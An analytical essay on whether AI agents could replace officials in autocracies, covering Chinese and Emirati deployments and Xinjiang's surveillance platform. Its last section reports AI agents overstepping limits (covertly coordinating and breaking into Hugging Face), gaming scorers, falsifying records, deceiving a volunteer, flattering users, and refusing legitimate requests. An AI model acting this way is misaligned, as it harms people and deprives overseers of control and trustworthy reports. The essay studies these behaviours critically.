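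The table assumes that mistakes are independent, which is probably too simple. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a similar pattern, a permit office's system would repeatedly fail the same kinds of people, such as farmers with handwritten land deeds, and running their files again would not help. The ministry could send those files to human clerks, but only if it knew which ones the system got wrong.

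Some errors are also much worse than others. When experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, they rated about 3 percent of the failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, so it failed catastrophically on fewer than two tasks in 100. At that rate, a district that handles 100,000 cases a year could have up to 1,800 such failures. Newer models may well have a lower rate, but an average benchmark score would not show it.

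### What the tests leave to people

People would still have to negotiate and supply the physical force in Lian's last mile. A tax official may accept half of a debt now because he believes the business will otherwise close, and he has to judge whether its owner is bluffing. GDPval excludes communication between people. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user whom the agent can question, but only six of its 108 tasks were designed to test whether the agent knows when to ask. The simulated user also answers from a fixed set of facts and has nothing to gain by lying.

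Another difficulty is that some facts are not written down. A village clerk may know that two brothers farm a field together although only one of them is on the register. An AI agent could ask about this if it recognized that it did not know. Artificial Analysis runs a related test of factual knowledge, which measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting ignorance. GPT-6 Astra brought this rate down from 92 percent to 51 percent, a large improvement, but it still gave a false answer in about half of these cases.

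Files can also contain false information. Some tasks in OSWorld 2.0 include outdated or contradictory records, and agents did poorly on them even though nobody was trying to deceive them. A factory owner who forges a maintenance certificate will make sure it agrees with the rest of the file, so an agent that checks only the file may consistently approve such forgeries.

Citizens also change their behavior once they learn how a system decides, whereas benchmark tasks stay the same. Suppose an agent decides 98 percent of last year's permit applications correctly, and its errors all involve one type of forged deed. If brokers discover the weakness and a fifth of next year's applicants use that forgery, the same software's accuracy falls to 80 percent. Brokers can fool human clerks in the same way, but they would have to fool many clerks separately, and a clerk might mention the odd deeds to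 a colleague.

Finally, an office can perform poorly even when the model it uses is accurate. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* describes a field study of a tax department that adopted a system for detecting fraudulent firms. Even after inspectors confirmed that a flagged firm did not exist, the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. Letting the software cancel a firm's registration by itself would remove the delay, but also the visit that showed whether the firm was real.

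## What autocratic governments have automated so far

Since early 2025, several autocratic governments have announced that AI will do part of their officials' work. In nearly all publicly known cases, software prepares a decision and a person confirms it. The main exceptions are simple approvals that ordinary software can decide by comparing databases. Almost every figure on how well the AI performs comes from the government that uses it or the firm that sells it.

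### Futian's digital employees

In February 2025 Futian, a district of the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen, began using 70 "AI digital employees". Li Xiaoming, the district official who coordinates the project, said each "employee" is an account, according to a newspaper report drawn from Xinhua and Red Star News (2025). The accounts are spread across 35 government units and run on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap, freely available models had become famous in January 2025.

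Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025) described the project in a briefing for legislators about to visit Shenzhen. The accounts have 240 uses, from correcting document formats to handling emergencies and attracting investors. Under rules that Futian issued in September 2024, each account has a human "guardian" who must confirm its output before it takes effect, so the software only partly replaces officials.

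Futian's personnel bureau used the term "robot employees" when it answered public comments on what was apparently a draft of these rules. It promised that departments would regularly appraise the robots and use the results to decide whether to keep them. The final rules call them "auxiliary robots". Gao Zeng, a deputy head of the district's data bureau, told reporters that the robots are not civil servants and do not fill authorized government posts.

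Xinhua described how the system handled the case of a Mr. Hu, who had broken his leg at work and was disputing his compensation. Staff at the labor arbitration office uploaded the hearing transcript, an assessment of his disability and the certificate confirming a work injury. The software looked up the rules and set out the key points, including the sum due. Staff checked and adjusted these, then produced the written award with one click. Xinhua reports that this took less than four minutes, whereas writing an award by hand often took more than four hours.

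If those four minutes included the checking, the staff cannot have checked much. In the GDPval tests, professionals took about a quarter as long to review a model's work as they would have taken to do the task themselves. At that rate, an award that takes four hours to draft would take an hour to review. The comparison is rough, because staff spent much of the four hours copying, pasting and typing. But an official who approves an award within minutes has to rely largely on the draft, much as a Ming emperor did when he had a pile of them to approve.

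The labor saved may also be modest. If the office writes 1,000 awards a year and saves the full four hours on each, it saves 4,000 hours, about the work of two full-time clerks.

Futian's other figures sound impressive but leave out what a ruler would most want to know.

| Task | Claimed result | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting document format | More than 95% accurate; review time down 90% | Whether the content was right |
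| Sending complaints to the responsible office | Accuracy up from 70% to 95% | Who judged which office was responsible |
| Assigning work across departments | Assignment 80% more efficient; on-time completion up 25% | Whether officials did the work well |
| Screening companies that might invest | 30% more efficient | Whether any of them invested |

According to Global Times, the figure for document format comes from a statement on Futian district's own WeChat account. The briefing for Hong Kong's legislature repeats it and other claims as reported, without checking them. There is no sign that anyone outside Futian measured the figure.

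In March 2026 Futian launched a second version that uses OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent then popular in China. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) gives the example of a business changing its health permit. The system downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives staff an opinion within minutes, while a manual review could take a full working day. A file may spend most of that day waiting in a queue, so the system probably does more to shorten applicants' waits than to cut staff costs.

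Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist of the firm that developed the system, says it can correct itself and credits it with "exponential growth in capability". He gives no measurements, and his firm has a commercial interest in the system. The launch publicity also promised autonomous decision-making, but China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) notes that the 2024 rules still require each department to assign someone to oversee the system.

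### DeepSeek, OpenClaw and the central guidelines

Chinese governments were using large AI models before DeepSeek became popular. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by the state think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 models that provincial and local governments had deployed. In February 2025, local leaders began telling their staff to use DeepSeek specifically.

In Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, the Communist Party chief asked city officials to use models such as DeepSeek in governing. The party's research office gave staff a manual that described AI as "an adviser and assistant" for the party committee's decisions. Officials in Laibin, in the southern region of Guangxi, received similar encouragement, according to TRT World, citing the South China Morning Post. The committees still made the decisions. Officials can also easily follow such an instruction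 without changing anything, by asking a chatbot for arguments that support what they have already decided.

Shenzhen offered DeepSeek to all its districts and departments the same month and added a chatbot to its public services app. The chatbot answers residents' questions using more than 90,000 policy documents and 680,000 stored questions and answers. It was nearly 90 percent accurate in testing, according to the Hong Kong briefing. Because the chatbot only gives information, a clerk can still correct its mistakes when the resident applies.

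An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on files and other software. In March 2026 Zhang reported for the news site ECNS that Yixing, in Jiangsu province, had installed an OpenClaw-based assistant to process documents, analyze public feedback and help departments coordinate. Shaoxing, in Zhejiang, had one to analyze documents, check compliance and plan work. Officials in Yixing said their system was meant to improve efficiency, but the report includes no data on whether it did.

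The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and some regional authorities warned of data leaks, unauthorized access and weaknesses in the software's supply chain. An outsider who gained control of an agent could use whatever access it had, such as permission to open every file in a city's complaints database.

Local governments have another reason to announce such launches. They want AI companies to invest, and a launch can advertise a city to the industry even if the agent does little to help the city's clerks. According to China Daily, Longgang, another district of Shenzhen, planned free OpenClaw deployment services and subsidies for one-person companies. A development zone in Wuxi drafted measures worth up to 5 million yuan per recipient.

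China's central government has tried to impose some order on how officials use AI. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's economic planning commission, lists 13 uses in government. They include answering the public's questions, drafting documents, inspecting roads and bridges with drones, and warning of disasters. In law enforcement, officials may use a model to record case data, look for leads, draft case reports, find relevant laws and earlier cases, and recommend what to do.

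The guidelines limit models to a "supportive" role. They also encourage offices to explore AI agents and robots, but do not define when an agent's actions would stop being supportive. An agent that drafts a fine is clearly supporting an official, but it is less clear whether that is still true of an agent that sends a factory a routine reminder, schedules a visit and closes the file when the factory complies.

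For a ruler, the most important rule in the guidelines may be the one on who runs the models. Provinces may supply models to the governments below them, and counties should, in principle, use a higher government's models instead of building their own. The stated aims are to avoid waste and the security risks of a fragmented system. But a province that ran every county's model could change the advice on factory smoke in all of them at once. Rozenshtein's cognitive proxy would need this kind of infrastructure. County officials could still ignore the advice, but the guidelines also call for regular audits of the models' logs, which could make it easier to see who had ignored it.

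### Sorting citizens' complaints

A ruler can learn from complaints which local officials are failing, and officials know this. Shenzhen merged 537 complaint channels into one and sorts the complaints into 18 main categories and more than 4,000 smaller ones, according to Soon Kueh's *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*. Social stability counts heavily in local officials' evaluations, and officials can also use the complaint data to show their superiors that they have met their targets.

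On the city's 12345 hotline, AI drafts a summary of each call, shows the operator relevant information and suggests which department should handle the problem. According to the Hong Kong briefing, this made responses more than 60 percent faster. Automated follow-up calls have replaced human ones and are reportedly more than four times as efficient. Such calls typically check whether the department solved the problem, so the software also does a small part of the monitoring of officials.

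Li said that the software in Futian assigns a complaint to the responsible office in a second. The district's rules require a guardian to confirm the software's output, but nobody can read a complaint and confirm the choice that quickly. Either the one-second figure covers only the software's suggestion, or the guardian does not check each case. Whether the guardian checks matters because a clerk who assigns complaints has the power to bury one about a friend or send it to an office that will ignore it.

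Even if software sorts every complaint, people still have to fix problems such as potholes. In Suqian, Jiangsu, AI assistants in neighborhood chat groups answer common questions and forward residents' opinions to "grid workers", each responsible for a small area, according to People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026). A grid worker could still do nothing and report the matter settled. Soon Kueh cites research showing that local officials manipulate their performance figures, and faster sorting does not remove their reason to do so.

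### Xinjiang's software for assigning tasks

The best-documented system for controlling people, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, creates work for officials. The platform combines data about residents of the Xinjiang region, where the Chinese government has subjected the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass detention and surveillance since late 2016. Police and other officials use a phone app to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the app and published the results as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

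The platform collects details such as people's height, car color, movements and electricity use. It flags anything it treats as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to somebody else, using unusually large amounts of electricity, or leaving one's registered area without police permission. An app then prompts an official to investigate. The official may visit the person's home, question them, check their phone and record the findings in the app. The platform also produces lists of people for officials to evaluate for detention.

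The software therefore influences whom officials investigate, but people still do the visiting, questioning and detaining. Supervisors can use the app to assign tasks to lower-ranking officials and track their progress, and it scores officials on how well they complete the tasks. A policeman who once could have overlooked a neighbor now has a task assigned to him, and his superiors can see if he ignores it. He can still make up answers to the questions he was supposed to ask, though someone may check them.

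The platform shows how AI can strengthen a ruler's control without reducing his staff. The more people it flags, the more visits officials must make, a step Lian calls the last mile. Xinjiang's authorities had enough obedient officials to make these visits on an enormous scale. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that up to a million people were held in political education camps.

This evidence is stronger than a launch announcement because the government did not choose what to reveal. Cure53, a Berlin security company, examined the app's code, and a person familiar with the app recognized the screenshots. But Human Rights Watch had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers. Its analysis shows what the November 2017 version of the app directed officials to do, but not how often they complied, how many flags were wrong or how the platform has changed since.

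Newer systems can carry out some decisions themselves. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes a city-management system that the computer company Lenovo introduced in March 2025, starting in the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang. One AI agent coordinates others that can both suggest decisions and carry them out, while people set the goals and approve crucial decisions. How much this replaces officials depends on which decisions count as crucial, since a city makes far more small decisions about things like traffic lights than decisions about protests.

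Weber imagines such a system barring protesters from public transport and adjusting their punishment according to their ideological progress, but he does not claim that either city has done this. He also writes that China's police follow a maxim of "digital assistants, not digital deciders", though he expects robots to make arrests eventually.

### Approvals and penalties without a visit

In 2018, years before it had DeepSeek, Shenzhen came close to full replacement when it began automatically approving some graduates' applications for official residency. Software compared each application with government databases and approved it if the records matched, so no clerk had to sign. The Hong Kong briefing lists such approvals "in seconds" among Shenzhen's current services, along with benefits that people receive without applying.

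This kind of automation suits cases that depend on a few reliable records, so the city needed good databases more than advanced AI. It also tends to automate approvals, and approved applicants have little reason to complain about the software. The main gain for a ruler is that a clerk cannot hold up a qualified applicant's file to get a bribe.

Penalties are harder to automate, because the person who loses money may dispute the facts. In Fuyang, Anhui province, street cameras detect vendors selling where they are not allowed to, and a loudspeaker asks them to stop. According to People's Daily, the system assigns the case to nearby officers if they continue. The camera replaces part of a patrol, and the warning may settle many cases, but an officer still has to decide what to do with a vendor who refuses to move.

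Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, lets agencies collect evidence of violations with electronic monitoring equipment instead of a visit, where other laws or regulations allow it. The agency must ensure the equipment meets technical standards, put up clear signs, and publish the equipment's location. It must also review recordings before using them as evidence for a penalty. The accused person has a right to see the evidence and respond. Under Article 42, at least two qualified officers must carry out a penalty unless another law makes an exception.

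In the factory example, a sensor could therefore replace the inspector's visit but not the official who reviews its readings. Instead of bribing the inspector, the owner would need to get that official to reject the reading as unclear. Publishing the sensor's location also creates the problem that He, Wang and Zhang found with China's river monitoring stations, because a factory that knows which chimney has the sensor can send its smoke up another.

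The leadership could change these legal safeguards. Replacing officials entirely would require new exceptions, which would be much easier to get in China than in a country with an independent legislature. So far the authorities have been cautious, at least with robots on the street. In May 2026 Hangzhou's traffic police put 15 humanoid robots on duty around a lake popular with tourists. The robots direct traffic and spot violations but cannot stop anybody, according to The Next Web's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*.

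For years, Russia's traffic police have used automatic cameras to fine car owners without the owner present. An official signs each decision electronically, but the signature does not guarantee careful review. In 2016 Moscow's traffic police fined a driver because his car's shadow had crossed a lane marking, and they canceled the fine after he complained. It is hard to tell whether the cameras have reduced the number of officers, because the Russian police have also struggled to fill existing posts.

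### The Emirati plan

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, has set the most ambitious public target. In April 2026 it announced that AI agents would take over half of its government sectors, services and operations within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister, who is also the ruler of Dubai, promising "autonomous execution and decision-making". This sounds like full replacement and goes well beyond the supportive role that China's guidelines allow.

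The announcement does not explain how the half will be measured. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services, and the ten most popular account for 90 percent of its cases. It could reach the target by handing 50 of the other 90 services to AI agents, while automating fewer than one case in ten. The announcement also does not specify which decisions would need a human signature or who would hear appeals.

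The government will assess ministers and agency heads on how quickly they adopt the technology and how well they understand it. This gives them a reason to move fast, but also to count a chatbot as an agent or leave a poor system running. The media office says the change will cut operating costs and employees will be trained to manage it, but does not mention job cuts.

Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* reports that by May the government was "identifying the requirements and mechanisms". It gives no figures for services transferred, error rates or staff reductions. The deadline is in 2028, so the lack of figures this early is little evidence of whether the plan will succeed. For now, the plan is evidence of an autocratic government's aims, and perhaps of what it wants others to believe.

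### Jobs, failures and secrecy

None of the Chinese or Emirati announcements reports that AI has eliminated a post. Xinhua's report on Futian claims that the software reduced labor costs but gives no figure. It also quotes a civil servant who had just passed the entrance exam and worried that AI might replace some posts. But officials described the software as a helper, and Li said its purpose was to free front-line staff from tedious tasks.

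A new technology can add officials before it removes any, and some governments have created posts for AI. Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments* describes new AI bureaus in the cities of Wenzhou and Zhuhai and in Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, which assigned dedicated staff to its bureau. These bureaus promote the AI industry as well as plan how AI is used, so not all of their work comes from automating government.

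AI may have caused job losses that would not appear in the announcements. A government can leave a post empty when somebody retires, or let a contract worker go. Hotline staff often work for outside companies, so replacing their follow-up calls with automated ones would not change the number of authorized government posts.

A fall in the number of officials would not prove that AI had replaced them. Vietnam, a one-party state, cut its provinces and major cities from 63 to 34 in July 2025 and abolished the district level of government, as part of a program to cut about a fifth of public jobs. The government also promoted online services, but the job cuts came mainly from merging offices.

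Governments can also automate work for reasons other than cutting staff. Shenzhen's official list of government AI uses includes a planned system that would read hospital bills and identify treatment unrelated to a worker's injury. The office could then check more bills with the same number of staff, and the insurance fund would lose less money.

Failures are harder to find than launches. Districts publicize new AI systems to impress their superiors and attract companies, but they have no reason to announce that staff stopped using a system six months later. If 100 districts launched an agent and only the 20 that found it useful published results, an outsider would see 20 successes and no failures. China's local governments did roll back the Zero Trust anti-corruption system, but it is unusual for such a rollback to become public.

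The central guidelines come closest to an official admission that such failures happen. They warn against "digital formalism", which includes adopting new technology for its own sake, building duplicate systems, and forcing staff to use systems that do not help. The warning does not show how common these problems are, because it may have been partly meant to prevent them. But the authorities would have had little need to warn against forced use if every department had found the software as useful as Futian says it did.

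The public record may exaggerate how well AI works in ordinary offices, but it probably understates the use of AI in policing. Governments like to publicize faster permits, while security agencies have reasons to hide how they choose whom to detain. Outsiders know the details of Xinjiang's app because Human Rights Watch obtained a copy. Some of the most important uses of AI against a ruler's opponents may therefore be missing from the record.

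## Whether AI agents obey, in experiments and incidents

Most of the systems that governments have announced handle routine paperwork, so their use shows little about how an AI agent would respond to an order that a human official might refuse. Experiments on language models and accidents during AI companies' own tests are better evidence. They bear on both whether AI carries out orders that people would refuse and whether it stays within its orders. A ruler would want an AI agent to do both, but a system could do one without the other. For example, it might draft any arrest warrant he asked for but also, without being asked, break into a bank's computers to find the suspect's address.

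### Orders to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison of people and machines under the same orders. It used a standard test of honesty, in which a participant sees a die roll and earns one cent for each point he reports, so claiming a six every time pays best. In this version, 390 people in the United States wrote short instructions telling an agent how to report ten rolls for them. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to the language model GPT-4. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the instruction's writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

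People and AI models nearly always obeyed instructions to report die rolls honestly. When the person giving the instruction wanted a six reported every time, many human agents reported the true rolls instead, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 percent of these requests and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent.

Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had an agent declare the income, which was taxed at 35 percent, with the tax going to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60 percent of the instructions to declare nothing, a smaller share than in the dice task. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully.

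The gap widens if several officials or machines must each comply for an order to succeed. An order would succeed about 6 percent of the time with three officials who each have a 40 percent chance of complying, compared with about 86 percent for three machines that each have a 95 percent chance.

The gap between human and AI obedience is probably smaller outside the experiment. An official in an autocracy who refuses an order may lose his career or his freedom, while a participant who refused lost only 50 cents. Most of the policemen at Józefów obeyed a far worse order. The models tested also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

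Prohibitions reduced the cheating but seldom ended it. The researchers tried a general reminder about integrity, a statement that misreporting the roll was dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They put each either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) or at the end of the user's message. A flat ban at the end of the message worked best. In the dice task, it was the only one of the six combinations that stopped the three newer models from cheating most of the time.

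Weak bans on cheating are a bigger problem for a ruler whose own officials want to cheat him than for one who wants his agents to cheat and would leave the bans out. If a county leader could tell the inspection system to falsely record that a factory complied, the system might be more likely to do it than a human inspector. The ministry could ban this in the system prompt, where the county could not delete the ban, but in experiments bans worked less well in that position.

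The way people gave instructions also changed how much cheating they asked for. In two earlier experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, Köbis and colleagues compared people who reported their own rolls with people who used a simple computer program to report them.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
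| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out what they want. A minister who would hesitate to tell his inspectors to invent violations might feel comfortable turning up an AI agent's "revenue" setting. His staff would have no illegal order to refuse or leak.

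### Requests to abuse power

Misreporting a die roll is a minor offense compared with what AI developers' rules forbid their models to do. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested whether five models would help with 138 requests inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as building a mass surveillance system or spreading disinformation. Some requests were direct, while others used euphemisms, were spread over several messages, or came inside documents. In the hardest cases, Hall asked for a routine change to a computer program whose code made its authoritarian purpose fairly obvious.

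When Hall ran the tests in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. But all five complied with almost all the programming requests. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what it was for.

The programming requests most resemble government work. A ministry that wanted to punish the families of protesters would not need to reveal that purpose to the AI agents in its benefits office. It could ask one agent to match two lists of names, another to update a column in a table and a third to stop payments to everyone marked in that column. Human clerks can also miss the purpose of such a task, as the staff who checked health codes in Henan may have done, but they may hear from a neighbor what has happened to the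 people on the list.

Hall used language models to score the answers and had not yet compared their scores with those of human raters. The tested models also had no system prompt, whereas a government could write one that presents every request as lawful public business. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic now uses these scenarios to train and evaluate its models, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on them. A model trained on a test may do worse on requests that were not in its training, so Hall wants to keep new scenarios secret. Free Systems also concedes that a powerful official can always get around a model's guardrails.

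A broader test, *PowerBench* (2026), measured how 24 models responded to requests that would shift power from one party to another. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests that would give the user power and 14.5 percent of those that would take power from somebody else. They refused requests that would do both more often, but still only 23.6 percent of the time. That is six percentage points more than the other two rates combined, so the models seem to treat the combination as worse than the sum of its parts.

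The differences between models' refusal rates matter more to a ruler than the average, because he can choose a model that rarely refuses. In *PowerBench*, the rates for individual models ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 percent. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a commentator's blog post about a later run of Hall's test with 20 models, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. It argues that training a model to refuse dictators also makes it less useful. Comparing a leading model with an older, weaker one is poor evidence for this, but a ruler would not necessarily want the most compliant model to run his tax office.

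### Refusals that help a ruler

Models also refuse to help people get around bad rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help evading rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, often after discussing why the rule might not deserve obedience. If a farmer asked how to avoid an unlawful land seizure, such a model might sympathetically explain his rights but refuse to help him use them.

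Other research suggests that models may be more cautious about criticizing governments that punish criticism. *An Export We Don't Want*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on user content, compared how models handled requests for politically critical material about five countries that had and enforced laws against criticizing the authorities and five that did not. Models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent about the permissive ones, even though the researchers sent the requests from an internet address in Australia.

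These results cast some doubt on the hope that AI could replace the protection citizens get from reluctant officials. A lazy clerk who loses a dissident's file obstructs the state, but a cautious model may obstruct the dissident, because his request looks more like rule-breaking than the ministry's does. If the same model drafted officials' decisions and answered citizens' questions, it could process a confiscation order and then refuse to help the victim appeal.

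### Agents that exceeded their orders

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could exploit weaknesses in software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 3.5 percent of them took part in the attack.

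Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They were not trying to gain political power or harm Hugging Face. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but took part anyway.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar account. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were also trying to defeat a check that the scorer did not contain. Breaking into another company's systems did not improve their scores.

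The agents also took direction from each other. One recognized that its instructions did not authorize an action against Hugging Face and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A ruler who replaced his officials with agents would therefore have to worry about whose orders they accepted, as well as whether they obeyed him. A human official who receives a strange order from a colleague can check it with the ministry, although the colleague may have chosen someone unlikely to check.

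OpenAI was slow to detect the problem. One of its teams saw signs of unauthorized communication in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its importance. A security alert on July 19 led the company to the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. Nobody was reading the agents' messages, although there were tens of thousands of them, far more than most human plotters leave behind.

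Some agents altered the records of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. This weakens one of the main advantages of AI agents over human inspectors, their automatic records, which are useful to a ministry only if the agent cannot change them.

METR's investigation had limits. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and they had so much data to review that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging future investigations had affected some of its editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

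The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behavior later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into public software and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any agent caused real harm.

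Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, exceeding its authority in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models did not exceed their authority in their 44 runs. The actions within a run were closely connected, and later agents sometimes built on what an earlier one had left behind, so a ministry could not expect these same rates in ordinary use.

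AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means, though other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI could not tell whether the agents always knew the people they were deceiving were real.

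The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many tasks the companies' agents did in total, but the spread across companies makes it harder to blame all the incidents on one company's carelessness.

Persistence can make an agent more useful but less obedient. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authority without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head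 of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

An inspection agency would face the same choice. If a factory owner refused to hand over his electricity records, an agent that stops at obstacles would close the case, while one that works around them might get the records from the power company without permission. A ruler might welcome the second agent at first, but object if it obtained his own family's records the same way.

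Obedience can rise or fall from one model version to the next. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, but then found in testing that the next version was worse. A ministry therefore could not assume that an update to a trusted system would be as obedient as the version it replaced. OpenAI caught the problem before release, which suggests that testing can work, at least when the tester is willing to delay a product.

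### Telling the user what he wants to hear

An agent can follow every instruction and still mislead a ruler by flattering him. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too agreeable. The company later said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training had weakened its other protections against flattery. The update had done well on standard tests before its release, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

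A ruler's office could repeat this mistake accidentally. If staff rewarded an AI adviser whenever the ruler liked its report, they would train it to please him. When a system is trained on the approval of thousands of users with different opinions, their preferences can partly cancel out, which wouldn't happen with only one man's approval.

The problem goes beyond a single faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared how 11 models and human respondents reacted to people's accounts of their own behavior. The models approved of the user's actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. Participants in the experiments also rated flattering answers as better and put more trust in the models that gave them. A ruler who tried out two AI advisers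 before choosing one might therefore pick the more flattering one.

However, Cheng and colleagues compared models with ordinary people who had no reason to fear the person asking. Nobody has compared a chatbot's honesty with that of a minister who fears the ruler.

### The cost of political training

A government may also want its models to avoid politically dangerous topics, and Chinese rules require this of AI services. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, whose models anyone can download. It posed the same requests about China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. Their refusals also depended more on whether the request would help people organize than on whether it favored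 the government.

This caution could interfere with the state's own work. The Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse requests to mobilize people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. A party official's software might therefore refuse to help organize a patriotic rally. Some models also refused requests for criticism that would not help anyone organize, even though they could distinguish criticism from mobilization when asked.

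Chinese censorship has traditionally left room for some criticism, partly because the leadership learns from it. If officials used a model that avoids criticism to sort complaints, it might soften or omit the ones the leadership most needs to read. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but they found that models answering in Chinese more often changed the subject instead of openly refusing. An official reading a summary of 10,000 complaints could easily overlook such an evasion.

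There is some evidence that politically sensitive details in a request can affect a model's work on unrelated tasks. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write computer programs and added irrelevant details about who would use them. The model produced code with serious security flaws about 19 percent of the time without these details, but about 27 percent of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this could be an unintended effect of the model's political training, though it could not confirm the cause. A ministry that used such a model might get its least secure software in regions it most wants to control, such as Tibet or Xinjiang.

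Another result from 2025 suggests that political training does little harm to a model's general abilities. The AI company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on topics that the original model avoided, and reported that its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. If political training had badly damaged those abilities, removing its effects might well have raised the scores. The two findings are compatible, since a model may be competent at nearly everything and unreliable only when a politically sensitive word appears. Both companies had a commercial interest in their results, and neither tested a model on official work.

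### Impossible targets in a government office

No experiment has put AI agents in an autocratic bureaucracy or compared them with its officials. In the cybersecurity tests, the testers used weak safeguards and unusually difficult tasks to find out what the agents could do. An agent that issues fishing permits would have fewer tools and little reason to attack another organization, so the failure rates in those tests do not apply to a permit office.

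Agents exceeded their authority in about 8 percent of AISI's runs, and even a much lower rate could trouble a large state. If the rate in government offices were a thousand times lower and the offices handled 200,000 cases a day, agents would still exceed their authority about 16 times a day. Most of these breaches might be trivial, such as opening a file without permission, but the government would have to find them to know that.

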